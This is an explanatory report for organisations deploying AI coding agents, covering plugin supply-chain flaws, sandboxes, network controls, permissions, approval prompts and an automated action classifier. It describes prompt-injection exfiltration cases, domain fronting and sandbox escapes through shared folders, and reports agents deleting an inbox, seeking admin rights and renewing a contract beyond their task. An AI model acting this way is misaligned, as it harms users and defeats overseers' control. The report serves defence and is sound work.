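The flaw arose because Git lets a project's owner give a branch (a named line of development) almost any name, including one that looks like a commit hash. If a branch and a commit share a name, Git may choose the branch, as Constantin explains in *Plugin4Shell* (2026). Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could use this to supply different code while the agent reported a clean installation of the pinned version. Gemini CLI had a variant of this problem. The fix is to check which commit Git actually retrieved and stop the installation if it doesn't match the pinned one.

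Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' public pages on September 27.

| Agent | First fixed version | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, released June 16 | AIR says Anthropic confirmed the fix, but the release notes don't mention it |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | The list of changes includes a check on pinned plugins |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No such check in its list of changes |
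| Gemini CLI | None planned | AIR says Google confirmed that it is retiring the product |

Digital Matters found no vendor advisory or CVE number, so these version numbers come from AIR and the public release pages. GitHub's documentation had described pinned plugins as immune to changes in a branch, which would have misled a careful deployer who read it.

AIR calls the attack "zero-click" and says it left millions of agents vulnerable. Sakis (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, adds that the attack is zero-click only when automatic updates are on. The attacker must also control the plugin's repository. AIR itself indicates that GitHub rejects branch names that look like hashes, which blocks the attack on every agent except Gemini CLI. Many plugins are on GitHub, so an attacker may have been able to reach far fewer people than use these agents.

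Copilot users without a fix can limit themselves to plugins hosted on GitHub or in repositories that their own organisation controls. On any platform, deployers can also do the missing check themselves by hashing the installed files and comparing the result with the approval record.

### What an internal marketplace adds

An internal marketplace is safest if it distributes the organisation's own copies of approved plugins. If it only links to the publishers' repositories, an attacker who takes one over can still try to change what employees receive. AIR reports that 925 skills already in use were open to such a takeover, affecting 134,000 agents. Those figures are AIR's own, but Holzbauer and colleagues also found abandoned GitHub addresses, which confirms that the danger exists.

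AIR argues that no marketplace can fully prevent Plugin4Shell, because the agent does the checking. That holds for a marketplace that sends agents to other people's repositories, but an organisation that serves its own copies removes the control the attacker needs. AIR also says customers of its own marketplace were not affected, which suggests that a marketplace's design matters.

An allowlist can then restrict employees to the internal marketplace. It should specify both the plugin's name and the approved hash, because a list of names alone would also allow later versions. Digital Matters advises organisations to control who can add plugin sources. Otherwise, an employee or a manipulated agent could add a public catalogue and bypass the allowlist.

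Signing also shows who approved a file. The reviewer signs the approved copy, and the platform or an installation script rejects anything without that signature. A publisher's signature is less useful because it shows only where the file came from. The attacker in Zenity's case published a Python package through a service that ties it to a repository's automated workflow, so an accurate record of its origin would have led to the attacker's own repository.

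Automated checks can save reviewers time. Microsoft offers a scanner that looks for passwords and keys in a plugin's files and for known flaws in its Python dependencies. It also reads skill files, but it skips test files, examples, most documentation and the folders that hold finished builds. A reviewer should check the skipped files by hand, since an attacker can read the list of exclusions.

The marketplace is also software that needs security updates. JFrog reports that OpenAI's models found previously unknown flaws in self-hosted copies of Artifactory, JFrog's product for storing software packages. JFrog protected its cloud customers, but organisations that ran their own copies had to install the update themselves. A small firm may therefore be better off with a private code repository and a one-page list than with a server it has no time to maintain.

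### What Agent Plugins 1.0 requires

Agent Plugins 1.0, the shared format from August 2026, makes reviewing a little easier because the reviewer knows where to look. According to Apache Magpie, a collection of agent skills, a valid plugin is a folder with a plugin.json file at the top and its skills in a fixed place. An mcp.json file can list MCP servers. Publishers may also need fewer packages. Gules, in *Agent Plugins Explained*, describes a company that had been maintaining four plugins for a single MCP server.

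According to Agentpedia, the standard leaves many matters to each platform, including installation, registries, permissions, authentication, updates and hooks. The Agentic AI Foundation says this is deliberate, because version 1.0 is meant only to let different platforms find and load the same parts. A plugin can therefore meet the standard without being signed, pinned or reviewed.

Support for the standard is spreading. Google joined its core maintainers on the day of its release, according to GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026). But in August, no single description file worked with every platform, so Magpie shipped both shared and platform-specific files. Two platforms could therefore load different parts of the same folder. The reviewer should check which file the organisation's platform reads and look especially for hooks, which the shared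 format leaves out.

The standard may later cover more. Vercel, which proposed it, says features can stay specific to one platform until there is agreement to standardise them. A required content hash would be a good candidate because every platform could check it the same way.

### Updating without losing the benefit of a pin

Pinning a plugin to its approved version blocks harmful updates, but it also blocks security fixes. Two WordPress cases from July 2026 illustrate this. Pixee (2026) reports that WordPress released emergency fixes on July 17 and forced them onto websites automatically. Researchers reproduced one of the flaws within minutes of its disclosure, so a website that waited a week to update would have been vulnerable for most of that time. Wordfence (2026) found a backdoor in a new version of a WordPress video plugin two hours after someone had put it there, so the websites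 at risk were those that had updated immediately.

Waiting helps only if someone examines the new version in the meantime. A one-day wait would have kept out most of the malicious npm releases in Santos-Grueiro's study. In Zenity's case, the attacker tried both PyPI and skills.sh. Researchers spotted both PyPI packages within two hours, but the harmful skills stayed on skills.sh for about three weeks. A one-day wait makes sense for a registry that many researchers watch, but it would not have blocked those skills.

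This is how four policies would handle a new version on the day it comes out, assuming the deployer hears about any problem as soon as someone finds it.

| Policy | Malicious version found within two hours | Malicious version found after three weeks | Urgent security fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update immediately | Installs it | Installs it | Same day |
| Wait one day | Avoids it | Installs it | One day late |
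| Wait one month | Avoids it | Avoids it | One month late |
| Wait one week and read the changes, with an exception for security fixes | Avoids it | Avoids it if the reviewer notices | Same day if a reviewer is free |

The last policy is the best for most organisations, but an attacker can call any release a security fix, so the exception should apply only if someone other than the publisher confirms the flaw or a reviewer can see it in the old code. The reviewer should still read the changes and run a short trial. If nobody can do this the same day, the organisation can switch the plugin off until someone can. Most plugins are easy to do without for a day, so this option removes much of the conflict between pinning and patching.

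The platform needs a different rule because it is harder to switch off and its fixes may be unannounced. Anthropic fixed Plugin4Shell three months before AIR publicly described the flaw. A deployer who installed only announced security fixes could still have been running the old version when attackers learned about the flaw. Installing platform updates routinely, after a few days on a test machine, would have prevented that.

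Suppose Fernhill releases Slotfinder 1.4.3 and calls it a security fix. The reviewer compares it with version 1.4.2 and finds six changed lines that correct a real flaw in how the script reads dates from an invitation. The new version also adds a web address that collects usage statistics. The reviewer copies the six lines into the firm's version, leaves out the address, repeats the trial and records a new hash.

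## What does a sandbox protect, and what does it leave exposed?

A sandbox limits the damage when a careful review misses a malicious plugin or when a legitimate plugin brings in a prompt injection. It can protect the computer well if it covers every part of the agent. It does much less for email, cloud storage and other online accounts, because the agent uses those with valid credentials.

### Five ways to isolate an agent

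Programs open files and connect to the network by sending requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. If an agent shares a kernel with the rest of the computer, a flaw in that kernel can let the agent escape its sandbox.

The lightest form of isolation uses restrictions built into the operating system. Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux can run a command with access to a set of permitted files and block everything else. A container gives a program its own files and view of the system, but still uses the host's kernel.

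gVisor adds another kernel layer to a container. According to Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*, it intercepts the container's requests and handles them in a separate kernel that runs as an ordinary program. A small virtual machine, or microVM, has a full kernel of its own and virtual hardware. Docker, best known for its container software, offers microVMs for coding agents. A deployer can also give the agent a separate computer or cloud account.

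| Form of isolation | What it shares with the host | Cost to the deployer | What an escape requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | The kernel and any files the rules allow | Little setup, but some commands fail | A gap in the rules or a kernel flaw |
| Container | The kernel and any shared folders | Building and updating an image | A flaw in the kernel or container software, or a dangerous setting |
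| Container with gVisor | Shared folders, with a layer in front of the kernel | Linux only, with more setup | A flaw in gVisor, usually combined with another in the host |
| Small virtual machine | Hardware and any shared folders | More memory and another system to update | A flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine |
| Separate computer or cloud account | Only the networks, files and accounts that the deployer connects | A second system to pay for and maintain | Stolen credentials or a flaw in a connected service |

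The entries on cost and escape are general judgements, not measurements. Google calls gVisor the strongest isolation available, but compares it only with the other options in Gemini CLI. Anthropic considers a dedicated virtual machine stronger than containers or operating-system restrictions.

### Escapes that don't break the sandbox

A project folder shared by the agent and the user may let an attacker get around the sandbox without a flaw in the kernel. Hostile code in the sandbox can change a file in that folder, such as a build script. When the user later runs the script outside the sandbox, it runs with all of the user's permissions. This works even if the agent ran in a virtual machine.

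Platforms try to protect the files that other programs run automatically. For example, Codex makes a project's .git and .codex folders read-only, and Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to its own settings, editor settings and the scripts that run when a terminal opens. Neither platform can protect all the source code this way, because the agent has to edit it. Anthropic advises that, after an unattended session, users review every folder they had left writable.

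Exceptions to a sandbox can also undo its protection. Docker commands don't work in Claude Code's sandbox, so a deployer may let them run outside it. Anthropic warns that Claude could then edit a project's Docker settings and have Docker act on them with the user's full access. Giving the sandbox access to Docker's control socket, through which programs control Docker, is just as dangerous, because Docker can start a container that reads any file on the host.

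### What do the main platforms isolate by default?

The defaults below come from the vendors' documentation. The Codex entries rely mainly on OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, and the OpenClaw entries on OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, *Configuration* and *Tool and agent permissions*. All four platforms change often, so deployers should check the entries against the version they run.

| Platform and date | Default | What the sandbox covers | Plugins and MCP servers | What switches it off or weakens it |
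|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, October 21, 2026 | Off | Shell commands and the programs they start | Hooks and local MCP servers run outside | Excluded commands, retries outside the sandbox, or turning off file isolation |
| Codex, June 7, 2026 | On, with no network access for commands | Local commands, which can write only in the workspace and temporary folders | Trusted MCP tools run outside | The "danger-full-access" mode or the --yolo option |
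| Gemini CLI, August 20, 2026 | Full sandbox off | The whole program | Local servers that it starts should inherit the limits | Starting it without the sandbox option, or approving extra access for a command |
| OpenClaw, September 7 to October 26, 2026 | Off | Tools such as commands and file edits | Native plugins run in the gateway, outside | Mode "off", or "non-main", which leaves the owner's main chat on the host |

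Claude Code's sandbox would contain the Slotfinder script because the agent runs it as a shell command, but it would not contain the same code packaged as a local MCP server or a hook. To contain the code in any of these forms, a deployer has to run the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime. The runtime is a research preview that applies the same operating-system restrictions to an entire program.

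Claude Code can run commands outside its sandbox even when the sandbox is turned on. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless the deployer has set failIfUnavailable, which makes it stop instead. Claude may also retry a command outside the sandbox after it fails inside. A rule that already approves the command also approves the retry, so the user may see no prompt. An organisation can forbid these retries by setting allowUnsandboxedCommands to false.

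Claude Code's sandbox doesn't work directly on Windows, so Anthropic tells users to run it in WSL2, Microsoft's way of running Linux inside Windows. WSL2 can pass the host requests to start Windows programs. Without an optional filter that blocks these requests, a sandboxed command could start a program that the sandbox doesn't cover.

Codex has the strictest default of the four. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that Codex's limits also apply to programs that a command starts, such as Git and test runners. Trusted MCP tools run outside the sandbox by design because they often need to reach an issue tracker or database. Datadog Security Labs, the research group of a monitoring company, found that Codex started a project's local MCP server as soon as the user trusted the folder, before the user typed a request.

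On a Mac, the default profile of Gemini CLI's full sandbox stops commands from changing files outside the project but lets them read widely and use the network, so malware could still read a login key and upload it. Stricter profiles limit reading or send network traffic through a proxy. A project's folder can also contain its own sandbox profile, according to Google's *Gemini CLI configuration*, so anyone using a stranger's repository should choose a profile from elsewhere. Google also offers a separate sandbox for individual tools, which has its own setting.

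OpenClaw's sandbox is much stricter, but the deployer has to turn it on. Its default settings use Docker with no network access, a read-only system folder and an account without administrator rights, and the agent can't see its usual workspace. But the sandbox doesn't cover the gateway or the native plugins that run inside the gateway. To contain the plugins too, a deployer has to put the whole gateway in a container or on another machine.

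Sandbox defaults can change when one product runs another. Codex normally has a sandbox, but according to OpenClaw's *Codex approval and sandbox modes*, Codex runs without its sandbox or approval prompts by default when OpenClaw starts it locally. If OpenClaw's own sandbox is active, OpenClaw disables the parts of Codex that would run commands on the host. A deployer who assumes Codex will keep its usual protection could end up with neither sandbox.

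Docker makes a similar change for a better reason. Its microVMs run Gemini CLI without approval prompts and turn off its built-in sandbox, because the virtual machine provides the isolation (Docker). Docker advertises "no path back to the host", but it warns in *MCP gateway* that local MCP servers added through the gateway run on the host and can use any host files and credentials available to them. A hostile server could therefore use those files and credentials without escaping the microVM.

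### OpenShell

OpenClaw can use OpenShell, a sandbox from the chip company NVIDIA, instead of Docker. The gateway stays where it is and sends commands and file operations to the OpenShell environment. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes two ways of handling the agent's files.

In "mirror" mode, the default, OpenClaw copies the local workspace into OpenShell before each command and copies the results back afterwards. This is convenient for someone who edits the same files, but it also brings back anything a hostile command has changed. In "remote" mode, OpenClaw copies the workspace once and then leaves the agent's version in OpenShell. Harmful changes stay there until someone moves them, so this mode is safer for testing an unfamiliar plugin. But recreating the sandbox deletes the remote copy, including any work not saved elsewhere.

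Docker's default of no network access doesn't apply to OpenShell, which limits network access through its own policy, so a deployer has to check that policy separately. Cyera found file-path flaws in OpenShell, so the sandbox itself also needs updates.

### Controlling the network

Sandboxes often let commands read more than they need, so blocking the network may be all that stops a command from sending out a secret it can read. Claude Code's sandbox can read most of the computer by default, including files that hold passwords and keys, unless the deployer forbids access to them. Codex deployers can add rules that hide particular files, and OpenAI's *Permissions* gives the example of blocking every .env file, where developers often keep keys.

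The strictest policy blocks every outgoing connection. Codex does this for commands by default, and so does OpenClaw's Docker sandbox. Many tasks then fail because the agent can't download software or contact an online service.

A list of allowed destinations is less disruptive. In Claude Code, sandboxed commands can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks the name of the requested site and allows or refuses the connection. The list starts empty, and in the normal mode Claude Code prompts the user about each new site.

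In Codex, by contrast, commands given network access can connect anywhere unless the deployer also turns on a separate feature called network_proxy. Turning on only the proxy has no effect because the network stays off. A deployer who turns on only network access could wrongly believe that a list restricts connections.

### How data leaves through an allowed destination

A site's name doesn't show whose account will receive the data. Suppose a deployer allows github.com so the agent can download code. Hostile code in the sandbox can then upload a client file to the attacker's GitHub repository, and the proxy detects only a connection to a permitted site. Meged's leak through Hugging Face worked on the same principle. Permitting fewer sites helps, but any site that accepts uploads from strangers has this weakness.

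A program can also hide its real destination from the proxy through a technique called domain fronting. It requests an allowed site by name but puts a different destination inside the encrypted part of the connection. If both sites use the same hosting service, the service may deliver the request to the hidden one. Claude Code's proxy normally doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can't compare the two names. For deployers concerned about this risk, Anthropic recommends a custom proxy that decrypts and inspects connections.

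Codex blocks site names that lead to private addresses, such as those inside a company network, but an attacker who controls a name can change its address after the check. OpenAI acknowledges that the check reduces this risk without removing it, and advises deployers facing hostile sites to add a firewall that controls the actual connections.

Network rules for the commands an agent runs may not apply to its other tools. Claude Code's list of allowed sites doesn't limit WebFetch, its built-in tool for reading web pages. A manipulated agent could still leak secrets through its page requests. Deployers need to restrict the web tool too or run the entire platform behind one firewall. Either way, they have to allow the connection to the AI provider, which receives the user's prompts and the files the model reads.

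Network records are still useful when a block fails. When OpenAI investigates alerts about its own use of Codex, it uses logs that include the user's request, tool activity, approvals and blocked connections. These logs can help a security team tell an honest mistake from an attack.

### Keeping the key outside the sandbox

A proxy can also hold the credentials, so that code in the sandbox can't read them. Claude Code offers this for passwords and keys that the deployer lists. The sandboxed command receives a placeholder instead of the real key. When the command sends a request to an approved site, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the key. If the command prints its settings or uploads them to an attacker's server, only the placeholder leaks.

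The deployer should name the sites that may receive each key. Otherwise, the proxy inserts the real key in requests to every site on the allowed list. Hostile code could then try sending the placeholder to an allowed site where the attacker can read posts, and the proxy might replace it with the real key.

This feature requires an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt traffic. On a Mac, it blocks credential files completely, so tools that log in with those files stop working. It covers only sandboxed commands, so a local MCP server outside the sandbox can still read the real key if it has access to the file.

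Cloud services use related methods. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, a proxy keeps the user's GitHub token outside the virtual machine and gives the agent a more limited credential. Codex's cloud version provides the deployer's configured secrets while it installs software, then removes them before the agent starts work. OpenClaw can send coding tasks to a disposable cloud machine with credentials that expire after ten minutes. All three leave an attacker with less to steal, but an attacker who manipulates the agent during the task can still misuse whatever access the task requires.

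### What have tests measured?

Few public tests measure how well these sandboxes contain agents or how much they slow them down. The most detailed hands-on test by users of the four platforms examined an OpenClaw installation with no sandbox. ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw’s Security Boundaries* (2026), an AI-written summary, describes a test of version 2026.9.3 on a Mac mini with a small Qwen model. The agent read, changed and deleted files outside its workspace and ran commands on the host. It refused one request to create a file outside the workspace.

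This result fits OpenClaw's documented defaults, so it isn't a sandbox escape. It shows that calling a folder a workspace doesn't necessarily confine the agent to it. The refusal is weak evidence of protection, because the agent made other changes outside the same folder. Before the test, OpenClaw's built-in security audit had warned that the sandbox was off while web access was on. Running the audit is a quick way to find the problem, but someone still has to act on the warning.

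The best-known figure for Claude Code's sandbox measures convenience and does not measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped. TrueFoundry, a vendor of AI infrastructure, reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal tests. Prompts fall because commands can run inside the sandbox without separate approval. A different mix of tasks could give a different reduction.

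Google calls the overhead of containers "minimal after first build" but gives no timings. The vendors describe compatibility problems in more detail. Most database programs can't connect from Claude Code's sandbox, and Git on a Mac can't connect from it over SSH, a common method. OpenClaw's default container has no network access and lacks Node, which many JavaScript tools need. Such failures can waste more time than the isolation adds, and people may be tempted to add broad exceptions to avoid them.

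A deployer can measure how much the sandbox disrupts work by running the same ten ordinary tasks with and without it and recording the time, failed commands and exceptions for each. To test the boundary separately, the deployer can ask the agent to run a command that creates a harmless file outside the permitted folders, then refuse any offer to retry it outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, typing the command directly usually doesn't test the sandbox, because the user's own commands run outside it. A second test should use a local MCP server, since a command sandbox may not cover it even when it works correctly.

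### Protecting the computer is different from protecting accounts

Suppose the accounting firm puts its agent in a virtual machine, allows connections only to its email provider and the AI service, and keeps the mailbox key in a proxy. An attacker then emails the firm instructions to forward last month's invoices. If the model follows them, the agent submits the message to the email provider and the proxy adds the valid key. The provider delivers the invoices to the attacker, even though every part of the sandbox has worked correctly.

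The firm needs different controls for different kinds of harm.

| What the attacker wants | What can stop it |
|---|---|
| Delete files outside the agent's folder | File limits |
| Upload client files to the attacker's server | A list of allowed destinations |
| Upload them to an account on an allowed site | Removing that site, or a proxy that also checks the account |
| Copy the mailbox key and use it later | A proxy that holds the key |
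| Send or delete the firm's mail through the agent | Narrower access to the mailbox |

An incident at Meta illustrates the last row, though no attacker was involved. Krebs on Security (2026) recounts how an OpenClaw agent began deleting the inbox of Meta's director of AI safety. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to rush to the Mac mini it was running on. Moving the agent to another computer would not have protected her mail, because the agent would still have had access to her account. Deployers should know how to revoke an agent's access from the email provider's website, so that they don't have to reach the machine first.

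A sandbox can also leave messaging exposed. One of OpenClaw's example configurations gives a public agent a sandbox and no access to files or commands, but still lets it send messages through Discord, Slack, Telegram and WhatsApp. By default, an OpenClaw agent with the message tool can also send messages to conversations other than the one it is in, including on other services. Someone who manipulates the agent in a public chat might get it to post in a private one. Deployers can restrict messages to the current conversation with two settings, one covering other conversations on the same service and one covering other services.

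In February 2026, Microsoft advised against running OpenClaw on an ordinary work computer. It recommended that organisations wanting to evaluate OpenClaw use a dedicated virtual machine or separate computer, give the agent its own low-privilege credentials, and let it reach only data that wasn't sensitive.

The accounting firm could follow this advice by giving the agent its own mailbox and having employees forward only the messages it needs. A manipulated agent could still leak those messages or send mail from its own address, but it couldn't read or delete mail in anyone else's mailbox.

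## Which permissions should an agent have, and do approval prompts help?

A sandbox does little to protect online accounts, so deployers have to limit what an agent can do in each account and require a separate decision before the most harmful actions. Most platforms ask the user to make that decision in an approval prompt, but users approve nearly every prompt.

### Where an agent's authority comes from

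An agent normally has the same permissions as the person who runs it, and can use any key it can read. A key usually works for whoever holds it until it expires or someone cancels it.

Online accounts often use OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program access without revealing a password. The program requests scopes, which are permissions such as reading or sending mail. If the person agrees, the service issues a token with those scopes. Someone who accepts a request for full access gives the agent all of it, even if the task needs only one folder.

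The security company Lakera reports that 70.1% of OpenClaw skills had more OAuth access than they needed, such as full control of a code repository when they only needed to read it. The percentage covers only the 221 skills that Lakera analysed in depth, out of 4,310 it collected, and Lakera doesn't explain how it chose them. At least seven in ten of the 221 must have used OAuth. That seems high for ClawHub, a marketplace that also lists plain instructions and local tools, so the sample may have favoured skills that connect to accounts. Lakera also appears to count skills that stored or reused tokens carelessly, which is a different fault from asking for too much access. The figure shows that excessive access was common in this group, but it isn't an estimate for all of ClawHub.

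Many of the skills also handled logins through a few outside companies, so a break-in at one company could expose the users of several skills at once.

### Giving the agent its own identity

If an agent works through an employee's account, nobody can tell from the mail log which of them sent a message, and blocking the agent also blocks the employee. An agent with its own account can have narrower permissions, leaves its own entries in the log, and loses access when someone disables that account.

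OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends giving each task its own token, which records the task's purpose and who started it. The agent exchanges this token for short-lived credentials that work only for a particular service and action. A small firm may not have the software for this, but it can still give the agent its own mailbox and its own user account on the file server.

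OpenAI also warns that stopping an agent and cancelling its access are different operations. A token the agent has already passed to another service may keep working after the agent stops, and cancelling a credential may not stop work already under way. Deployers should practise both.

The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 shows why it matters what internal tools can access. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attackers used an engineer's infected computer and one of Binance's own AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to attack the service that signs transfers. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, lists an "over-broad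 deployment permission" among the other causes and says that none of the other steps needed AI.

These accounts don't explain what the tool had permission to do, or whether the attackers tricked its model or gave it instructions from the engineer's computer. Either way, the tool helped them get from one employee's machine to two others. An approval prompt on the infected computer might not have helped, because the attackers could have answered it. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Binance rebuilt systems and revoked the affected engineers' credentials.

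### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) advises users to avoid combining private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out.

It can be hard to tell when an agent has all three. A mailbox contains both private data and text from strangers, and a tool that only reads web pages can still send data out, as Meged's attack on Claude Code showed. Willison describes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* how Anthropic tried to prevent this in its Claude chat service by limiting which addresses the web tool could open, but the tool could still follow links on pages it had already fetched. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter, and Claude spelled out the user's name, city and employer by following them. Anthropic has since removed the ability to follow such links.

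Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

If a task needs all three, Meta requires supervision by a person or another reliable check. A new session with an empty context doesn't carry over injected text from the old one. An agent's abilities can also change partway through a session. For example, it could browse the web, then lose its outside connections before opening internal files. The connections have to stay off because text from the web is still in its context.

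The last property in Meta's rule covers making changes as well as communicating, so the rule also applies when an attacker manipulates an agent into deleting records. Willison (2025) welcomes this in *New prompt injection papers* because the lethal trifecta describes only data theft.

### One assistant and two safer designs

Suppose the accounting firm wants an assistant that reads incoming mail, searches client files and sends replies. This assistant has all three parts of the trifecta. When a client asks for last year's tax return, the assistant finds it and sends it, but an attacker could email instructions to send the same file somewhere else.

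The firm could stop the assistant from sending email. The assistant would still read mail and search files, but would leave each reply as a draft for an employee to check. The firm would also have to block the assistant's web access and messaging tools. The firm would lose instant replies outside office hours, and checking 60 drafts a day at one minute each would take an employee an hour. An employee who gets used to good drafts might stop checking them.

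Even a message that stays inside the firm can leak data. Willison describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that could email its own user without approval. Those emails could include images from outside websites, so opening an email could send private information to an attacker. The firm should therefore show drafts as plain text.

Alternatively, the firm could remove the assistant's access to private data. The assistant would handle each incoming message in a new session, without client files or old mail, and could reply only to the sender. It could send tax deadlines, office hours or blank forms at any hour. But it couldn't find a tax return or tell clients whether their documents had arrived, so an employee would have to answer those messages. An attacker might still make it write something abusive or false from the firm's address.

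The first design is probably better for this firm, because most of its clients write about their own files. The second would suit a public enquiries address. Meta also suggests accepting mail only from trusted senders, but an accounting firm can't ignore new clients, and a trusted sender may forward a stranger's message.

OpenAI offers a similar choice in ChatGPT with Lockdown Mode, which restricts outgoing requests that could carry stolen data. Malicious text can still affect ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's security chief says the mode removes some functionality and isn't meant for everyone. Willison likes it because the restrictions don't depend on an AI model's judgement.

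### Objections to both rules

The Rule of Two can make a dangerous design look safe. In an addition to *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objects that the rule allows an agent to read untrusted text and change things as long as it has no access to private data. Such an agent can still do harm, as the public enquiries assistant shows. Meta itself warns that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that deployers still need to apply least privilege.

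Evoke Security (2025) objects to relying on human approval because it "shifts the burden to the user, which we know fails." This is a serious weakness in Meta's rule, which falls back on approval for the most exposed agents.

Both rules also exclude many useful agents. A coding agent, for example, often needs to read outside documentation, work on private code and publish changes. Meta acknowledges that background tasks fit its rule poorly because stopping for approval is disruptive or ineffective.

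The main argument for such strict rules is that filters for malicious text have a poor record. Willison describes a 2025 study in which 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. Most of the defences had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

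Neither rule measures how much access an agent has. "Private data" could mean one calendar or every client file, so a deployer who follows either rule still has to narrow each permission.

### Five ways to narrow access

| Control | What it limits | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Changes and deletions | Read everything in scope and leak it through another tool |
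| Short-lived tokens | How long a stolen token works | Misuse the token before it expires |
| Spending limits | The amount of money at risk | Make harmful purchases below the limit |
| Per-tool allowlists | Which tools the agent can use | Misuse a permitted tool |
| Separate agents for separate trust levels | What an agent exposed to strangers can reach | Pass instructions from one agent to another |

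Read-only access is a good starting point because many tasks need nothing more. The service that holds the data should enforce that limit, since an update can add new actions to a tool that previously only read data. Agents shouldn't set their own permissions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, and an automated check blocked it.

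Spending limits matter most when an agent can trade or buy computing services. Binance's Agent OS, a different product from the tool in the theft, has no built-in loss limit, according to OECD's AI-written summary *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026). Users have to set limits on subaccounts themselves. For coding agents, Willison recommends credentials for non-production accounts with strict spending limits.

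An agent can stay within its spending limit and still spend money on something outside its task. In an example from OpenAI, an agent that processes invoices notices that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse. It tries to renew the subscription so that its work can continue. The supplier and the amount may both be within its limits, but nobody asked it to commit the company to a new contract.

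An allowlist can also be far too broad. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands in advance. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can run almost anything. It isn't clear whether these percentages are of all users or only users with a rule. Either way, many people had given up most of the protection an allowlist could offer.

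Separate agents work best when they exchange very little. For example, one agent could read mail from strangers and pass on only a client number and a document type from a fixed list. A second agent could then find the document for an employee to send. If the first agent could pass on whole sentences, they could contain an attacker's instructions.

### Do people read approval prompts?

In May 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. By August its figure was 97%. Most requests are probably harmless, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. Users rejected 39% of Claude's proposed plans, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans than to permission prompts. However, they may have rejected many plans for reasons unrelated to security.

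Anthropic also paid for a more direct test, in which a research vendor had 1,053 professional testers work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, though approving the prompt did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the vendor was measuring.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the idea that repeated prompts wear people down, although the testers who saw that many prompts may also have been quicker to approve commands from the start.

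People might be more careful with their own files than in a test environment. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it wants customers to let Claude work for longer without interruption. Still, people in the test caught only one in seven dangerous commands, and even if they caught several times as many, they would miss many others.

Reducing the number of prompts might help. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports the 84% reduction in prompts from sandboxing mentioned earlier, which would turn 50 prompts into eight. But the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions, so a sandbox with fewer prompts shouldn't depend on the user noticing a dangerous command.

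### Should a second model approve actions?

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, an AI system that checks each action before it runs. The classifier looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. If it blocks an action, Claude can look for a safer method or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026.

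A classifier doesn't get tired, and it can check facts that a user may not know, such as whether code is about to go to a public repository. In the test with 1,053 people, auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same dangerous commands.

| Who blocked the dangerous command | Commands |
|---|---|
| Both the tester and auto mode | 137 |
| Auto mode only | 800 |
| The tester only | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

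Adding the human check to auto mode would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in this test. That number matters because a classifier can easily catch more attacks if it also blocks more ordinary work.

Anthropic also studied real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports auto mode, but users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so their tasks may have differed. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions.

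Other tests found more failures. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test with an older model, in which auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions (81%) that exceeded the agent's authority and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable actions. Actions that merely exceed an agent's authority may be harder to recognise than the clearly dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, which could explain much of the difference.

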